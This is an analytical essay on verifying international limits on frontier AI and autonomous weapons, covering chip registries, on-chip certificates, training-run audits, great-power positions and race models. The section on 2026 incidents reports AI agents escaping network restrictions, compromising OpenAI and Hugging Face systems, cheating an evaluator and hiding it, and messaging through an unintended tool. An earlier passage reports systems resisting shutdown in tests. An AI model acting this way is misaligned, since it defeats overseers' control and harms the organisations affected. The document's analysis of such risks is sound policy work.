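Some AI chips already contain security features that could supply this information. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved firmware. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data, so neither sees the other's secrets. Together, these features could let a chip sign a certificate showing which code and data had produced a model. In a more drastic version, a chip would slow down or stop unless it regularly received permission to continue. This would enforce the agreement as well as verify it, but whoever issued the permissions could also use them to disable a rival's data centres.

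The UK AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a pilot, with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, to run safety tests on a model without revealing confidential information. The participants wanted the system to work, but a treaty would have to rely on chips held by a government that might want to defeat the system, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the current features would withstand such an attempt. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official rating. Engineers usually can't repair hardware flaws after manufacture, so closing a serious one could mean replacing the chips. At $30,000 each, replacing 4 million chips would cost $120 billion, and about five times that many chips now exist.

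Chinese inspectors would also have to trust that an American designer had not built a secret weakness into the chip, and American inspectors would have the same worry about a Chinese designer. Separate devices attached to the servers could avoid this problem, because both governments could examine a simple device much more thoroughly than a processor with billions of parts. Some would copy a sample of the data passing between chips, while others would measure power use or heat. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for one such device, which would record a cluster's traffic for later checking. The design does not address undeclared clusters.

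Monitoring each chip closely might require manufacturers to produce millions of sensors. A single sensor for a whole rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise. A cluster of 100,000 chips can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If inspectors can account for its work only to within 5%, the margin of error is about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to hide a training run above the EU's threshold.

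### Checking a declared training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early and influential procedure for checking what chips have been used for. (Chinchilla was a language model from the company DeepMind.) It has three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a trace of the model weights in its memory, in a log that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every large training run, with enough information about the code, data and intermediate results to show where those weights came from.
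3. Authorities track the supply of chips so that nobody can collect a large number outside the system.

Inspectors choose chips at random, read their logs and check whether each trace matches a declared transcript. A trace with no match is a sign of undeclared training. Inspectors can also repeat short segments of a declared run on a computer they trust to check whether it produces roughly the same weights. A dishonest developer might invent a transcript for a run that never happened, or disguise forbidden data as permitted data. Baker and colleagues regard detecting such forgeries as an unsolved research problem.

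With random sampling, inspectors need to examine only a small fraction of chips. Suppose a secret run used 32,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips, about 0.16% of them. The chance that n randomly chosen chips include at least one of these is 1 − (1 − 0.0016)^n, which reaches 95% when n is about 1,900. A few teams of inspectors could examine that many in weeks. The calculation assumes that any chip in the world might be in the sample and that its log is genuine. If the violator used only chips missing from the registry, inspectors could examine every registered chip and find nothing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* describes other gaps, including older chips without logs, small training runs and the copying of finished models.

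A more careful violator could develop a forbidden training method on a small secret cluster and then use it for a large run at a monitored site, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out. The run would stay within the permitted amount of compute but produce a better model than the other parties expected. The paper suggests having inspectors review the code for new methods before a large run. This might work if companies agreed to show their code, but the inspectors would need to be nearly as expert as the people who wrote it.

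### People who might talk

The remaining methods rely on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret. A treaty could require companies to let their staff meet inspectors in person, and offer rewards and protection to those who report a violation. Inspectors could also interview employees and compare their answers. Intelligence agencies would continue to collect evidence without permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them rather than from its own work.

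Training a frontier model has involved many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A government would choose the 20 it trusted most, and their decisions would not be independent if they all feared the same secret police.

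The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how slowly this method can work. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments learned its true scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, about 15 years after the programme began. A delay that long would make the method nearly useless for AI. AI companies are more open than Soviet institutes were, and their staff change jobs often, so a leak would probably come sooner. But Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people needed, and with it the number of potential witnesses.

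### What could work now

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Intelligence, satellite images | In use, though not under any AI treaty |
| Whistleblower schemes, interviews | Familiar from other fields; could start quickly |
| Site inspections | Routine at nuclear plants; need an agreement on AI before they can start |
| Location and end-use checks on exported chips | Feasible within about a year for some methods |
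| International chip registry | Proposal |
| On-chip certificates | Limited versions and pilots; not secure against a determined state |
| Devices that monitor clusters from outside | Mostly designs |
| Checks of training transcripts | Research methods; forgery remains a problem |

Governments that wanted an agreement soon would therefore be much better at finding and counting chips than at learning what the chips do, and this should affect the rules they choose. A limit on the size of data centres, or an order to switch a site off, needs only the more mature methods. For example, an inspector can confirm that a building draws no power. A rule that developers must leave certain biological data out of training needs the methods that are least ready. However, the rules that are easiest to verify are also the crudest, since switching off a site also stops any medical research done there.

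False alarms could cause trouble even if the methods improve. If inspectors check 1,000 sites every month and 1% of the checks wrongly suggest a violation, they will have 120 false alarms a year. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if its parties treated every technical fault as deliberate cheating, and recalls the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons. It proposes that the parties agree in advance on a procedure in which the accused party discloses more and more information until both sides can attribute the anomaly to error or malice. Testing the equipment beforehand would show which faults are common.

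### What a chip count misses

Efficiency gains slowly undermine any system that looks for large sites. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, the site needed for an equally capable model would shrink from 45 megawatts to 5 in two years, below the size that satellites reliably find, and better chips would shrink it further. Baker and colleagues accept that no verification system could hold back a given capability forever. Their aim, which is more modest but more realistic than a permanent ban, is to watch the most advanced models and give governments time to prepare defences before others catch up.

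Developers can also spread a training run over several places. Thirty-two sites with 1,000 chips each would use about 1.4 megawatts apiece, and none would stand out when seen from above. Training across distant sites has been slow because the chips have to exchange so much data, but engineers keep finding ways to exchange less. A registry would still help because it tracks chips rather than buildings, and a whistleblower would help too. A million unregistered chips in small sites would be much harder to deal with.

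Military secrecy is likely to cause more arguments than any of these technical problems. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, so a government might agree to declare a military data centre, though probably not to disclose what it trained there. Negotiators could exempt a fixed number of military chips from monitoring, but exempting 32,000 chips would in effect permit a secret training run of 10^26 FLOP every three months. If they exempted military sites altogether, as the European AI rules do, a government could move its most sensitive work there.

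Even a perfect count of chips would not show what people do with a model after training. One site might use its chips to design vaccines and another to attack computer networks, while both draw similar amounts of power. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies 200 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight H100 chips, which draws about 11 kilowatts. Satellites would not find a server that small running a stolen copy.

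Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute rules would probably miss specialised military AI, which can be dangerous without much computing power. A registry of data-centre chips would not list the small computer inside a loitering munition, so it would not help an inspector decide whether the weapon is autonomous.

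## Why leading powers resist binding rules

Better inspections would help governments that want an agreement but doubt others would keep it. On autonomous weapons, some of the strongest military powers say they do not need a new agreement. The United States, Russia and Israel all argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report from the first day of the Review Conference. China and India are also reluctant, but their diplomats give different reasons.

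### What the governments say

The American delegate gave few reasons in September 2026, when the committee preparing the Review Conference met. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he welcomed progress in understanding how existing law applies to these weapons and called the CCW the best forum for more work. American delegates have said more in the GGE. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article by two outside scholars on a West Point blog, finds three arguments in every American intervention there:

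- The law already requires human judgment where it matters most, in telling civilians from combatants, weighing civilian harm and taking precautions.
- A fixed standard of human control would handicap American forces against adversaries who accept no such limit.
- Commanders, operators and the officials who approve a weapon remain responsible for what it does.

The United States also argues that no single standard could suit every weapon. A system that defends a base against drones may have to fire before anyone can react, while the operator of a loitering munition over a city may have more time to decide and many more civilians to consider. This is a good argument against a uniform rule, but a treaty could set different rules for different situations, as the ICRC has proposed.

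The claim that existing law suffices is weaker, because the law requires judgment without saying how much. The Lieber Institute article itself cites Lavender, Israeli software that reportedly marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as potential targets. Reportedly, operators often spent about 20 seconds on each, and about 10% of the recommendations were wrong. Lavender only recommended targets, so it was not an autonomous weapon. But if these accounts are accurate, a person can be formally responsible for an attack after exercising hardly any judgment. A more flexible standard also makes it harder to say that anyone broke the law.

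Russia also relies on existing law. In September its delegate added that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could do less harm, according to the United Nations transcript of the committee's second day. The day before, Russia had complained that some countries and campaigners used humanitarian concerns, many of which it said were invented, to justify new prohibitions. Russia may be right about some weapons, since a machine does not panic and may aim better than a frightened soldier. But a government that believed autonomous weapons could do less harm could still accept a ban on those whose effects nobody can predict.

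India puts more weight on its own security. In the same debate, its ambassador praised the CCW for balancing military necessity with humanitarian aims, and said that any instrument had to take account of states' "differing security realities". On landmines, he defended the needs of countries with long borders. India's position seems to have softened. It voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but was not among the five opponents in 2026. Its ambassador also welcomed the GGE's working characterisation and its "two-tier approach", which prohibits some weapons and regulates others.

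China's delegate told the committee that China favoured new rules for emerging military technologies and hoped for a plan of work that everyone could accept. He did not mention the narrow ban that China had proposed in 2018 and 2022.

China's proposal may be a sincere attempt to prevent machines that nobody can stop, or an easy way to look responsible while the United States and Russia take the blame for blocking a treaty. The record fits both readings because the ban would restrict China so little. China's abstention in the General Assembly in 2026 shows that its support for rules has limits, but it is not an open opponent. Its response to a broader ban, if anyone proposes one in 2027 or 2028, should be better evidence of its motives.

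### What may lie behind these reasons

Critics usually suspect that leading powers want to keep a military advantage. CNA reports that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. The best evidence is Chesterman's observation that states more able to deploy these weapons have been less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. Britain, France and Germany, which have large arms industries but are not superpowers, took a middle position before the Review Conference. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Reuters that they wanted to negotiate an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be binding.

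This pattern does not prove that states resist binding rules because they expect a military advantage, since the states most able to build autonomous weapons also tend to have the most dangerous rivals. Military capacity also cannot explain why the United States turned against the General Assembly's resolutions in 2025, because American forces had not become much more capable since the previous year's vote. Expected advantage probably explains why American governments of both parties have avoided a treaty, but the change of administration better explains the switch to open opposition.

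Wartime need is a plausible motive for Russia, whose army faces radio jamming in Ukraine and so has reason to want drones that need no operator. Stop Killer Robots says armed forces are now deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and cites reported uses of military AI by the United States in Iran and by Israel in Gaza. The degree of autonomy is disputed. Experts cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* see no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, while the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, points to media reports of early use in Ukraine.

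Russia already opposed negotiations two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Countries Take Small Steps Toward Limiting Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that officials told Reuters that India, Russia and the United States had objected to negotiations at the Review Conference of December 2021. The war has probably made Russia less willing to compromise, and it may also have weakened the pressure from other governments. Chesterman notes that many of them have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its cause.

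Public statements provide some evidence of the third suspected motive, distrust. The American argument about unconstrained adversaries assumes that only honest states would obey a treaty. David van Weel, then a senior NATO official, made a related point when he told a webinar that, against an attack by a swarm of drones, "you need AI in that case in order to be able to counter AI". His example supports an exception for defence against machines, which would still allow a ban on weapons that target people. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has warned against "quoting laws to men with swords", but IBTimes UK notes that he was not speaking about autonomous weapons, so the remark is evidence only of a general scepticism about law.

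Neither the American nor the Russian statement in the committee's general debate mentioned verification. If distrust were the main obstacle, we might expect the powers to ask for inspections. The omission is weak evidence, because the speeches were short and both governments know how hard it is to inspect a weapon for autonomy. Still, it fits better with a wish to keep their options open than with a search for a treaty they could trust.

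### The same governments on frontier AI

The United States is, if anything, more openly hostile to international rules on frontier AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. Three months later, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI in court.

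A US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in response to worries about the most capable AI models. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), officials decide in a classified process which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may choose to give the government access to them for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or permit. When the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, the United States sent a senior adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty.

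The administration is evidently willing to control frontier AI when it makes the decisions itself. It restricts exports of advanced chips, and a presidential memorandum, also from June, orders officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The government also held back Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and Tanner and colleagues report that several partner countries wanted reassurance afterwards that they would keep their access to American models. But the administration rejects rules that other governments could hold it to, which is also the simplest explanation for its preference for "appropriate" human judgment over a fixed standard in Geneva.

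The United States has sought international partners on these terms. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative to secure supplies of chips and rare earths, which had 24 signatories by the end of its June 2026 summit. At that summit, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

China has instead proposed a new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang put the idea forward in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organization. Chinese officials describe it as a way for countries to deepen cooperation on innovation, and say it will help those countries build their own AI industries.

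No Western country and few African ones took part. Experts at a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments. China's position on autonomous weapons is similar, in that it supports international rules in general but makes specific proposals that would require little of it. But China does regulate AI at home, and the same experts noted that its law includes categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk found in international safety reports. Some thought Chinese policymakers would not take catastrophic risks seriously until they saw clear evidence of human-level AI, while others thought recent American models and policies had already begun to change their minds.

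The G7 leaders met in France in June and invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch. Their declarations on AI focused on protecting children online. By the end of the summer, neither the United States nor China had offered at any of these meetings to limit what its companies could train.

### Two countries with most of the computing power

According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel estimated that roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% is in China. All other countries share the remaining 10%. These figures are approximate because companies and armed forces do not disclose every machine, but there is little doubt that the United States is ahead of China.

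An agreement between the United States and China could cover about 90% of frontier computing capacity. In Geneva, 128 parties had to accept every word, and the most determined objector was Russia, which has very little of this capacity. Russia could still block a text on frontier AI in a consensus forum, but the United States and China could make an agreement without it and lose little coverage. This is probably the most hopeful difference between autonomous weapons and advanced AI.

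However, each of the two has more at stake than most states do in an agreement on one type of weapon. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a government gains *g* if both sides keep an agreement and loses *L* if it keeps the agreement while its rival secretly cheats. Staying out is worth zero. If *p* is the chance that the rival cheats undetected, signing is worthwhile only when

(1 − p) × g > p × L, or p < g / (g + L).

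If being cheated would cost as much as the agreement is worth, the government can tolerate anything up to a 50% chance of cheating. If it would cost nine times as much, the limit falls to 10%. A secret stock of loitering munitions might give a rival an edge in some battles. A secret lead in general-purpose AI might help the rival's economy, intelligence services and weapons designers all at once, so both governments would want much better verification before they signed. (A danger that threatened both of them would raise *g* and make the agreement easier to accept.)

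The two governments would also have to decide who gives up what. Taking the panel's shares as units of computing power, three obvious formulas give these results:

| Formula | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 75 | 15 |
| Each cuts by half | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| The same ceiling for both, at China's present level | 15 | 15 |

China would be unlikely to accept for long a limit on total computing capacity that preserved the American lead of five to one. An equal limit at China's current level would require the United States to switch off 80% of its capacity while China gave up nothing. Naval powers faced the same difficulty in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. The treaty stopped an expensive race for more than a decade, but many Japanese officers resented the lower number, and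 Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Limiting the size of each training run instead would avoid setting a ratio between countries, though the country with more computers could still carry out more runs.

The remaining 10% also matters, because even 1% of the world's roughly 20 million frontier chips, or about 200,000, would be enough for six simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the speed assumed in the previous section. American companies own some of the capacity outside the two countries, and the US government could bind them directly. For the rest, it would have to rely on persuasion or its control over chip exports.

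### Companies that ask for limits

Private companies build nearly all frontier models, and in 2026 some of them asked for a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

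Some of the frontier AI developers that a treaty would restrict say they would welcome restrictions, as long as their competitors face them too. In the autonomous weapons talks, the governments with the most advanced programmes made no comparable appeal. An AI company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals without delaying the technology much. Companies that agreed among themselves to delay their products might also break competition law, so they have a reason to want governments involved. For a government willing to negotiate, their support would make an agreement easier to defend at home, and their engineers could help write rules that work.

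But asking for a slower pace is easier than accepting a particular rule. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept the need for regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. A leader may also gain from a slowdown that stops its competitors from catching up, so officials in Beijing might reasonably wonder whether an American company's call for restraint was meant to protect an American lead. Admitting outside evaluators is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because it burdens the company itself, but it does not oblige the company to slow down.

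Companies can lobby against limits just as effectively. Large parts of the economy now depend on their success, as Chesterman points out, so a government that slowed them down would risk a fall in investment as well as a military disadvantage. Company executives also have direct access to heads of government, as at the G7 lunch. Anthropic and Meta give opposite advice, so a president can easily find a company that agrees with him.

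A company's restraint can also conflict with what its government wants. In early 2026 Anthropic sought contractual limits on the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon refused and insisted on access for "any lawful use", according to the Lieber Institute article. The June memorandum on ending contracts makes it riskier for other companies to ask for such limits. The dispute shows that a company's support for limits does not guarantee its government's support, since the American government opposed Anthropic's limits on government use of AI even while defending human judgment in Geneva.

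### Models that anyone can download

In 2026 the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap depends on the test, and a model that matches earlier ones on a public test may do worse at other work. Even so, a gap of a few months limits what the United States and China could achieve by restraining only their leading companies.

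Suppose the leading powers agreed to withhold models that could break into well-defended computer networks, and the leading companies reached that level in January. If open-weight developers stayed four months behind, anyone could download a model with the same skill in May. Companies and governments could use those four months to repair the weaknesses that the closed models had found, but the agreement would have failed to keep the skill out of circulation.

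The obvious remedy is to include the open-weight developers. Many of the strongest are Chinese, so Beijing could restrict them, but it values China's claim to be a more generous partner than the United States, and a ban on publishing the most capable weights would weaken that claim. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought that China had helped other countries build AI capacity more through open models than through diplomatic commitments. Some said that firms elsewhere were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. A ban may become easier for Beijing to accept, because participants also saw Chinese companies moving towards staged releases for commercial reasons.

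An agreement between the two governments could stop future releases but not recall weights people had already downloaded. A developer in a third country could take the last permitted model and continue training it. If the original took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, as in the earlier example, and the extra training took 5% as much, about 390 chips could finish the work in 90 days. They would draw only about half a megawatt, far too little for satellites to detect.

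The four-month figure applies to followers while the leaders are still advancing, and the followers might slow down if the leaders stopped. Some of them train on the output of closed models or copy methods that the leading companies tried first. Without new models to learn from, they would have to make more discoveries themselves, with much less computing power. An American–Chinese pause could therefore last longer than four months before outsiders caught up, though nobody has tested this. Each additional country with a capable developer would shorten that time.

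## Humanitarian harm and shared catastrophic risk as reasons to cooperate

The United States and China would both give something up in a joint pause, even if outsiders took years to catch up, so each government would need its own reason to accept one. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have mostly argued on humanitarian grounds that machines may kill civilians or soldiers who are trying to surrender. People who want limits on frontier AI more often warn of a catastrophe that would harm everyone, including the country that caused it.

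A government that expects to use a weapon usually expects people in other countries to suffer most of the harm. It may care about them, or about being blamed, but restraint takes away a military option and mainly protects foreigners. But if a government believes that its AI programme might kill its own citizens, it has a selfish reason to stop.

Autonomous weapons also pose a shared risk, because they could start a war by accident. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test problems for AI models, includes an invented scenario in which two governments can reduce that risk by accepting verifiable limits on the weapons. The scenario is still a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government does better by refusing limits, whatever the other does. Each government's worst outcome is to accept limits while its rival takes the lead in weapon swarms.

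### A game for two states

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to race ahead with a technology or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. Whatever the other does, a state gets one more point by racing, so both race and get 2 points each when they could have had 3. Harm to people in third countries doesn't change this choice unless it lowers the governments' own scores. If blame for the harm took 0.3 points from a state that raced, racing alone would still give it 3.7, more than the 3 it would get by holding back.

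Now suppose racing could also cause a catastrophe in which each state would lose 20 points, even if it had held back. The chance is 10% if one state races and 12% if both do, so each state's expected loss is 2 points in the first case and 2.4 in the second. The last column of the table shows the same game if governments believe the chances are only 2% and 2.4%.

| What happens | No shared danger | Losses of 2 and 2.4 | Losses of 0.4 and 0.48 |
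|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| This state alone holds back | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Both race | 2 | −0.4 | 1.52 |

With the larger losses, a state whose rival holds back should do the same, because 3 is better than 2. But if the rival races, it should race too, because −0.4 is better than −1. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. Both states want joint restraint and neither gains by breaking it, but each has to be confident enough in the other. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint pays when

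3*q* − (1 − *q*) > 2*q* − 0.4(1 − *q*), or *q* > 37.5%.

With the smaller losses, racing is again the better choice whatever the rival does. The technology may be as dangerous as before, since only the governments' estimates have changed. In this example, racing stops being the better choice in every case once the chance of catastrophe from a single racer rises above 5%. Just above that level, restraint still requires a lot of trust. At 7.5%, for instance, a state would have to believe its rival was more than 58% likely to hold back.

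One sceptical government is enough to restore the stalemate. If one government puts the danger at 10% and the other at 2%, the sceptic races regardless, and the worried state, knowing this, races too. The worried state could try to persuade the sceptic with evidence, or pay it not to race. The sceptic thinks it gives up 0.6 points by not racing alone, so a payment of 0.7 would satisfy it. The worried state would keep 2.3 points, more than the 2 it would expect from racing alone.

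Researchers who model a race to superintelligence disagree about which game describes it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats it as a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game, because the race is so dangerous. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues find that whether it is a trust dilemma depends mainly on how bad governments think a loss of control would be. In their model, which assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, both states race when they fear catastrophe less than a rival's victory. They are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, and a pause is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller.

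In their model, the leader may also be frightened enough to pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake it and races. This outcome cannot occur between two identical states. This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper explains what frightened governments would do, but its evidence that governments are becoming frightened consists largely of open letters and opinion polls.

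### Dangers that states have shared before

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. A member of the boat's crew later died. In the following years scientists found radioactive strontium from bomb tests in milk and children's teeth. A superpower could not test in the open air without exposing its own population. In 1963, after five years of intermittent talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

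The Cuban missile crisis of the previous year had frightened both sides. Finke recalls that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of it leading to war at one in three or more. But the treaty also demanded little of the superpowers. They gave up the tests that contaminated their own people but could still improve their weapons by testing underground, and both carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Each could also detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. France and China refused to sign, and China continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

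The ozone treaty is an even better example of countries cooperating out of self-interest. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. American officials estimated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more than the cost of cutting ozone-depleting chemicals, even if the United States acted alone. DuPont, the largest producer, could expect to sell substitutes. China and India, which wanted cheap refrigeration, joined after richer countries set up a fund in 1990 to help pay for the change, much like the payment to the sceptic in the game.

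Climate change threatens everyone too, but a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost and receives only a small part of the benefit, most of it decades later. Finke reports that only 57 of the 194 parties to the 2015 Paris Agreement had submitted their new national plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. A shared danger gives a state a selfish reason for restraint only to the extent that its own restraint makes it safer. Frontier AI resembles nuclear testing more than climate change in this respect, because the United States and China hold most of the computing power and each could remove a large part of the danger by itself. But the economic cost of restraint is closer to that of cutting emissions, since governments hope to use AI throughout their economies.

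A recent disaster doesn't guarantee agreement either. The World Health Organization estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years. Governments still needed more than three years to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement of May 2025, and the United States left the talks before the end. The remaining countries postponed deciding one of the hardest questions, what countries should receive in return for sharing virus samples. Governments disagreed more about who would get vaccines than about whether pandemics were dangerous.

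In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one work that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. As long as the United States is ahead in AI, China could likewise see a freeze as designed to preserve American dominance, even if it took the danger seriously.

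### What is known about the danger from AI

Nobody can measure the danger from frontier AI the way scientists measured strontium in teeth. In July 2026, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision, will follow their instructions. Cases of AI systems disobeying instructions are accumulating. In laboratory tests, systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising tests, so a good result is less reassuring than it used to be.

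The panel did not conclude that a catastrophe was likely. It said, for instance, that AI was lowering the expertise needed for biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk was poorly understood. It also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to act. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, was blunter, saying in remarks quoted in Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason for caution, but it does not give governments a number to use in the game.

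Survey estimates of the risk vary widely. According to Roussel and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. These answers are guesses about an unprecedented event, and they depend on how the question is worded. Many researchers also gave much lower figures, so sceptical and worried governments can both cite experts.

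Even people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI disagree about what the danger is. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a meeting that October at which a working group tried to list the conditions under which AI systems should be allowed to design better successors. Everyone in the group was sceptical, but their concerns differed. One condition was that the AI must not take over most of the universe with space probes. Some proposed repairing weaknesses in computer networks first, while others wanted a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with the good of humanity.

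Conitzer thinks the proposals differed so much because the participants imagined different futures. In one, AI is a much stronger version of today's systems and still acts mainly through computers. In another, it runs factories and robots by itself, and in the most extreme one, people can no longer understand how it thinks. Better network security would help a lot in the first future and perhaps hardly at all in the last. Two governments could therefore agree that the danger was serious and still disagree about which limits would reduce it.

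### The incidents of 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past restrictions on their network access and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on the incident by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, found that no human had directed the individual steps. The agents had also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a software tool that nobody had meant them to use for communication, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. The American broadcaster VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal.

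These incidents could push governments to cooperate on AI, as fallout did on nuclear testing, but governments can interpret them in two ways. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives both. The immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more serious concern is that today's training methods can give agents goals nobody assigned them, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it.

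If careless security was the whole problem, a country can largely fix it at home and then carry on racing. But if the training methods are at fault, every country that uses them has the problem, and making the systems more capable may make it worse. The brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, explains that a more competent system makes fewer random mistakes but is also better at pursuing a wrong goal. Weak security alone can't easily explain why the agents concealed what they did, so the possibility that the training methods are at fault deserves weight. But the panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, or when it might happen.

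Governments responded mostly with talks. In late September the United States and China agreed to continue discussing advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, including uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face attack and said AI companies could slow down whenever they wanted. His position is closer to the view that the company was careless, and it leaves the remedy to the companies. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought these limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations allowed.

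The panel suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, since failures cross borders and no single country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. Even states racing each other therefore have a selfish reason to share information, which is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down. But the Hugging Face agents came from an American company, and the damage was small compared with that of a pandemic. Officials in Beijing could reasonably treat the incident as an American problem until a Chinese system did something similar.

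### Whether warnings make racing worse

Warning governments about a powerful technology may also make them want it. In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be interested. The letter helped start the American effort that led to the Manhattan Project.

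For example, suppose a warning convinces both governments in the game that racing alone is worth 6 points instead of 4. A lone racer then expects 4 points even after the loss of 2, compared with 3 from joint restraint. Racing is now the better choice whatever the rival does, even though both governments believe the danger is 10%. Joint restraint would become stable again only if the estimated danger rose above 15%.

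*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to race. A simple example shows part of the reasoning. Suppose the rival will race anyway and a second racer adds no danger. With an expected loss of 10 points, a state gets −9 if it holds back and −8 if it races. Racing would still be one point better if the expected loss were 100, because the state faces the same loss either way.

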